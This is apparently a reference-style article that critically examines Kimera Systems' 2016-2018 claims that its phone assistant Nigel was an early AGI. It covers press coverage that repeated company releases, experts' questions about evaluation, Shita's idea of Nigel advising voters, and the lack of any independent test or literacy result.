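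At least one writer took the term literally. *Kimera Systems Nigel AI Gets Open Beta On Android* (2017) describes Nigel as expanding on the usual methods of machine learning and neural networks. By July 2018 the supporter who described the subnets was calling them an alternative to neural networks, which he said had "yet to provide any substantive results". AlphaGo, which relied on deep neural networks, had beaten one of the world's best Go players more than two years earlier.

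### Deep learning since 2017

Shita himself made a more careful objection, that deep learning only recognizes patterns. He said many others in the field shared his view that there was "little to no hope" of deep learning turning into AGI.

Today's language models are deep neural networks, and they have done far more than that criticism would suggest. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the 100% result in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In the test, a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it that March, in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. Also in November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what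 the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), called the two big open problems in optimization.

These systems may still be recognizing patterns in some sense, but if so, pattern recognition can do much more than Shita allowed. He could still cite evidence that they are not AGI. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them. But deep learning long ago passed Kimera's 2017 goal for Nigel, which was to read and write at an elementary school level.

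Shita remains a critic. System Malfunction's *AI Critic*, an interview subtitled *What Happens When Everyone Believes LLMs are AGI?* (LLMs are large language models), introduces him as the founder of EraNova Global, which studies what intelligence is, starting from physics. The series features researchers who doubt that current systems are the path to AGI.

His theory now treats a goal as "a physically realizable future state". This improves on the 2018 definition because it includes the goal again, which distinguishes the person moving the cup from the cat. It still doesn't specify which actions a machine should take to reach that state.

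## Press coverage and the question of evidence

Almost everything known about what Nigel did comes from Kimera. Several outlets covered the software in 2016 and 2017, but most relied on the company's press releases, and no known article is by a reporter who tried Nigel.

### Reprinted releases

The supercomputing news site insideHPC ran Kimera's launch release in August 2016 and its cinema release in September, with few changes and no outside comment. Each piece opens by saying that Kimera "announced" something, then presents the company's claims as plain statements. In the September piece, insideHPC called the cinema result a "groundbreaking achievement" without attributing the phrase to Kimera.

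Angela Guess, writing for the data-management site Dataversity, quoted the same press release but identified it as one. She also kept a passage that insideHPC had cut, in which Steve Ardire said no company had announced "anything close to what Kimera just achieved". In the original release, Kimera Systems identified Ardire as an adviser to AI start-ups "including Kimera", so the only praise came from someone working with the company. Ardire added that reaching the milestone on smartphones was a strong sign that Nigel could scale. The test shows that the software ran on phones, but because the number of phones was not stated, it is little evidence that Nigel could run on millions.

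When the beta opened in June 2017, 33rd Square used the words "Kimera says" to attribute the claim that Nigel could solve problems as people do. *Kimera Systems Nigel AI Gets Open Beta On Android* was less careful, telling readers that Nigel had received "no real guidance" and that Kimera had just handed it over to users. Kimera's engineers had in fact sent the testers to the cinema, but the company left that out of its June release, so a writer relying on the release would not have known. The article also described Nigel's message "Everyone is here except you" as "snark" that Nigel had presumably picked up from its user, though it noted that Kimera had mentioned no such ability. The sarcasm is not evidence that Nigel learned this, because a programmer could have written the sentence in advance.

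Small trade sites often reprint press releases, and doing so is not dishonest. But five articles that repeat Kimera's statement about the silenced phones provide no more evidence than the statement alone.

### Etzioni's two questions

In August 2016, GeekWire called Kimera's claim "controversial" and asked Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, for a second opinion. Etzioni replied by email with two questions: "What can 'Nigel' actually do?" and "How do we evaluate it?"

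GeekWire attributed Etzioni's skepticism to most experts' view that AGI was years or decades away. On its own, that is a weak reason for doubt, because experts can be wrong, and Kimera cited the same forecasts to show how much it had achieved. But Etzioni's questions were good ones regardless of when experts expected AGI.

Kimera partly answered the first question, what Nigel can do, with its examples of the meeting and the menus. Those are things Nigel did, apparently once or in one place. A full answer would also include how often it succeeds and where it stops working.

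A claim of general intelligence is hard to test because it covers tasks that nobody has yet given the system. A company that picks its own examples can show only the ones that worked, or build the software around them. To avoid this, Kimera could have given outsiders a finished version of Nigel and let them choose the tasks afterwards.

Suppose the outsiders chose 20 everyday phone habits, allowed a week of observation for each, and ran a simple counting program on the same data. If Nigel learned 15 habits and the counting program learned 14, Nigel would have shown little beyond counting. If the counting program learned only 4, Kimera would have had a result worth explaining, but it would still fall far short of AGI because all 20 tasks involve running a phone. Kimera published no test of this kind.

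### An adviser for voters

In September 2017 the BBC interviewed Shita about a much more ambitious use for Nigel. Its article mentions "a certain amount of scepticism in the tech world" but doesn't name any skeptics. It describes Nigel's achievements as limited and gives the silenced phones as the only example. Most of the rest is about what Nigel might become.

Shita wanted Nigel to advise people on every aspect of their lives, including how to vote. (Siri, when asked how to vote, replied that this was "a very personal decision".) He argued that politicians would find it much harder to "brainwash" an AI with access to a lot of information, and that it could tell voters when a politician was lying or probably wrong. He expected people to listen to Nigel because they would have learned to trust it, and because it would be more in tune with their emotions than a leader they had only seen on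 television. He thought it could have helped British voters make a better-informed decision about Brexit, though the result might have been the same.

Shita had already taken legal advice about Nigel's possible role in politics, but he said Nigel was "still way off participating in politics". That was realistic, because by Kimera's own account Nigel could not yet read a political text.

### Adopting a user's views and changing them

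Shita told the BBC that Nigel's whole purpose was to work out its user's views and adopt them. His extreme examples were that "if you are a racist, Nigel will become a racist" and that a left-leaning liberal's Nigel would become a left-leaning liberal. But he also said that Nigel "might push you to change your views, if things don't add up".

These two aims are compatible if Nigel adopts a person's goals and corrects only their beliefs about how to reach them. The lunch feature Kimera described in June 2017 would work this way, since it took a user's fitness goals into account. A voter might want shorter hospital waits but favor a candidate who had voted to close the local hospital. Nigel could tell her about the vote without trying to change her goal.

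Racism is a harder case because racist views usually include factual claims. A user might believe that immigrants commit most of the crime in his town when police figures show that they don't. Shita said Nigel would fully adopt a user's views, but it could not do that and also correct this belief.

Shita wanted Nigel to catch politicians' lies, but in June 2017 Kimera Systems said he expected it to end up "reasoning and viewing reality in the same way as its users". Software that did so would accept claims from the same politicians as its user, and so would miss their lies.

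Nigel could still look for contradictions among a user's own views, which may be what Shita meant by things not adding up. Suppose a voter wants lower taxes, more money for hospitals and no extra borrowing, and would leave the rest of the budget alone. She can have any two of these, but not all three. Nigel could point that out without any political opinions of its own. But to push her to change her views, the algorithm would have to choose which of the three to argue against, since her views don't settle that, and each choice might lead to a different vote.

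Shita said there was "no political conspiracy" because everyone has their own Nigel. That is a fair answer to the worry that Kimera would give all users the same opinions, but it is less reassuring about Nigel pushing users, because the same algorithm would determine for every user what didn't add up. A slight tendency to argue against tax cuts would push many voters in the same direction, even if nobody at Kimera intended it.

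Kimera's 2018 design, which has shared nodes and personal agents, might solve this problem, because Nigel could take its facts from the network and its values from the user. But then its model of reality would no longer match its user's, and whoever controlled most of the nodes would have considerable influence over what voters believed.

Nothing Kimera reported shows that Nigel could persuade people to act differently. In the company's cinema and babysitter dinner examples, Nigel repeated what users had already done.

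### Work and Elon Musk's warnings

The BBC article also covers what AI might do to jobs. Shita was relaxed about a world in which machines do all the work. He imagined people "free from labour" to pursue their own interests, and did not expect them to sit on the couch eating potato chips.

Ian Goldin, professor of globalisation and development at Oxford, was less hopeful. He agreed with Shita that AI could help expose political lies, but he thought the threats from technology were growing as fast as the benefits and that politicians were not talking about them. He expected faster innovation to leave people behind sooner and widen inequality. He cited Oxford research suggesting that Donald Trump owed his 2016 victory to voters who had lost their jobs to automation. As for hobbies, he pointed to research on "diseases of despair" among poorly educated white working-class Americans, and said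 people put out of work by machines were more likely to drink themselves to death or attempt suicide.

Much of this disagreement depends on money. The people in Goldin's example had few prospects and often little income, while the people Shita imagined could apparently afford their hobbies. Goldin's evidence does not show that life without work is bad for people who are financially secure, but Shita needed to explain who would support them. Kimera's promise to share revenue with beta users was part of an answer, though the company gave no amounts.

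Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, had warned that unregulated AI could be catastrophic for humanity. According to the BBC, "AI evangelists" like Shita saw meddling politicians as the enemy and Musk as "misguided, at best". The article does not quote Shita on Musk, so Shita's reasons are unclear. This view is in some tension with Kimera's own publicity, because if Nigel really was an early AGI that would eventually take on humanity's biggest challenges, regulators had good reason to be interested in it.

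### How "way off" became "next year"

Slattery (2017) retold the interview in *Robot developed that helps you vote, AI taken too far?* for the trade magazine Computer Business Review. The article now appears on Tech Monitor. A caption says Shita "hopes Nigel will be able to assist with voting by next year", but the text describes this as "still a way off", which is consistent with what he had told the BBC.

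The mistake may have come from a quotation that joins two separate remarks. In the BBC article, Shita first says that "hopefully eventually" Nigel will know enough to help with elections. A few paragraphs later, he gives reading and writing at grade-school level as the goal for "this time next year". Slattery put the reading goal first, linked it to the elections with "Then", and dropped "eventually". The one-year goal in the joined quotation still covers only reading and writing, but someone writing a caption in a hurry could easily think it includes help with voting.

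Other changes also made Nigel sound more finished. Slattery left out the skepticism and the BBC's judgment that Nigel's achievements were limited. She kept the left-wing user whose views Nigel adopts but left out the racist one. She also wrote that Nigel "was launched in August 2016 across the US, Europe, Africa and Asia", when Kimera had said only that it selected private beta users from those places. She called the software a "robot" too, an error for which the BBC was partly responsible because its headline had used the word.

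### The open beta

Opening the beta in June 2017 was Kimera's best response to Etzioni, because anyone with an Android phone could see what Nigel did. Kimera said that "several of the world's leading tech giants", venture capitalists and AI research groups had already taken part, but named none of them. It also offered beta users a share of revenue, which may have been a sensible way to attract them but gave them a financial interest in Nigel's reputation.

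No independent test or user review of Nigel has surfaced. Product Hunt's *Nigel AGI launches* (2017) dates the software's launch on the site, where people post and discuss new products, to 17 October 2017. The site's *Nigel AGI* listing, which calls the software "a knowledge-based AI assistant for your phone", has no followers or reviews, and its discussion page has no comments.

Many products attract no attention on such sites, so the empty listing is only weak evidence about Nigel's abilities. The general lack of user accounts is somewhat stronger evidence, because Kimera counted more than a thousand participants in its two beta tests. If Nigel had learned something surprising on even a few of their phones, at least one participant would probably have written about it.

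### The webinar and the borrowed quotation

On 18 April 2018 Kimera Systems invited the public to a "Technical Deep Dive" webinar on 3 May. No recording or independent account has surfaced. A detailed explanation could have helped outsiders rebuild the algorithm and test it, but Kimera would still have needed results to show that its software worked.

In the same announcement, Kimera quoted Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, under a heading about the AI industry's perspective on AGI. Domingos said that inventing a master algorithm, a single method able to learn anything, "would be one of the greatest advances in the history of science". He did not mention Nigel, and his "would be" suggests that nobody had invented such an algorithm yet. Kimera used the line again in its white paper, reposted as *KIMERA has produced a series of videos*, but replaced "it"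 with "[AGI]", which made the quotation look more relevant to Kimera's product.

### The university partnership

The partnership with Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), a university in New York State, was potentially much better evidence. Kimera Systems said in April 2018 that RIT had approached the company, supported its approach based on quantum mechanics, and would be the first university to integrate AGI into its teaching and research. Kimera said it would share its technology with RIT that fall. The newspaper Newsday's website carried the company's announcement, "Rochester Institute of Technology backs Kimera's Quantum Mechanics based approach" (Kimera, 2018), which a reader could have mistaken for the newspaper's own reporting.

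Kimera gave more detail in the white paper, where it cited a story on RIT's news site. It wrote that AGI was "a big claim" that called for scientific skepticism, so it was delighted to have RIT involved. Kimera said the university had already done "due diligence" on the theory, algorithm and overall architecture, and would then use the technology in faculty and graduate research, "as well as validating its current implementation".

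Nigel had therefore not yet been validated. The due diligence might have been a careful technical review or a few meetings, and Kimera did not say who did it or what they concluded. A university might also want to study an unusual system without believing it was an AGI. Independent researchers with access to the software could have answered both of Etzioni's questions, but no results from RIT have surfaced. The work may never have started, so the lack of results doesn't mean Nigel failed a test there.

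Kimera's white paper warned token buyers that the existence of AGI "cannot be proven without substantial further development". This warning fits the situation better than Kimera's publicity does. In August 2016, the company said it had "validated" Nigel's ability to learn and react in various situations. It issued the warning later, after what it described as RIT's due diligence.

Kimera blamed the lack of proof on unfinished development, which is a problem with the product. A defender could argue that nobody can strictly prove general intelligence, because researchers don't agree on a test for it, but that wasn't the reason Kimera gave. The company also told buyers that the tokens' value depended heavily on Nigel's performance and on Kimera's public image. It promised annual financial reports after the sale, along with at least a year of a documentary about its "successes and failures".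 These might have helped buyers judge the company, but they would have come too late for anyone deciding whether to buy.

### The literacy forecast

Kimera made one prediction that outsiders could have checked easily. In June 2017, the company said Nigel would learn to read and write at an elementary-school level within a year. By the time Shita repeated the prediction to the BBC, the deadline had moved from June to September 2018. Schools routinely test these skills, so Kimera could have given it an unfamiliar story and published Nigel's answers to questions about the story.

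There is no known report that Nigel met either deadline. When Kimera Systems called its technology a working model of AGI in April 2018, ten months into the first forecast period, it did not mention reading or writing. The white paper text reposted that July includes no literacy result either, though such a result would have been a strong selling point.

The forecast also casts doubt on Shita's account of the meeting reply. At the launch, he said Nigel could give a meaningful answer to "Is everyone there?" because it would understand the question. Less than a year later, Kimera was still hoping that Nigel would learn to read like a schoolchild. Both statements could be true, since a young child can recognize a short sentence without being able to read a story, but together they make it more likely that Nigel recognized a particular kind of message than that it understood English.
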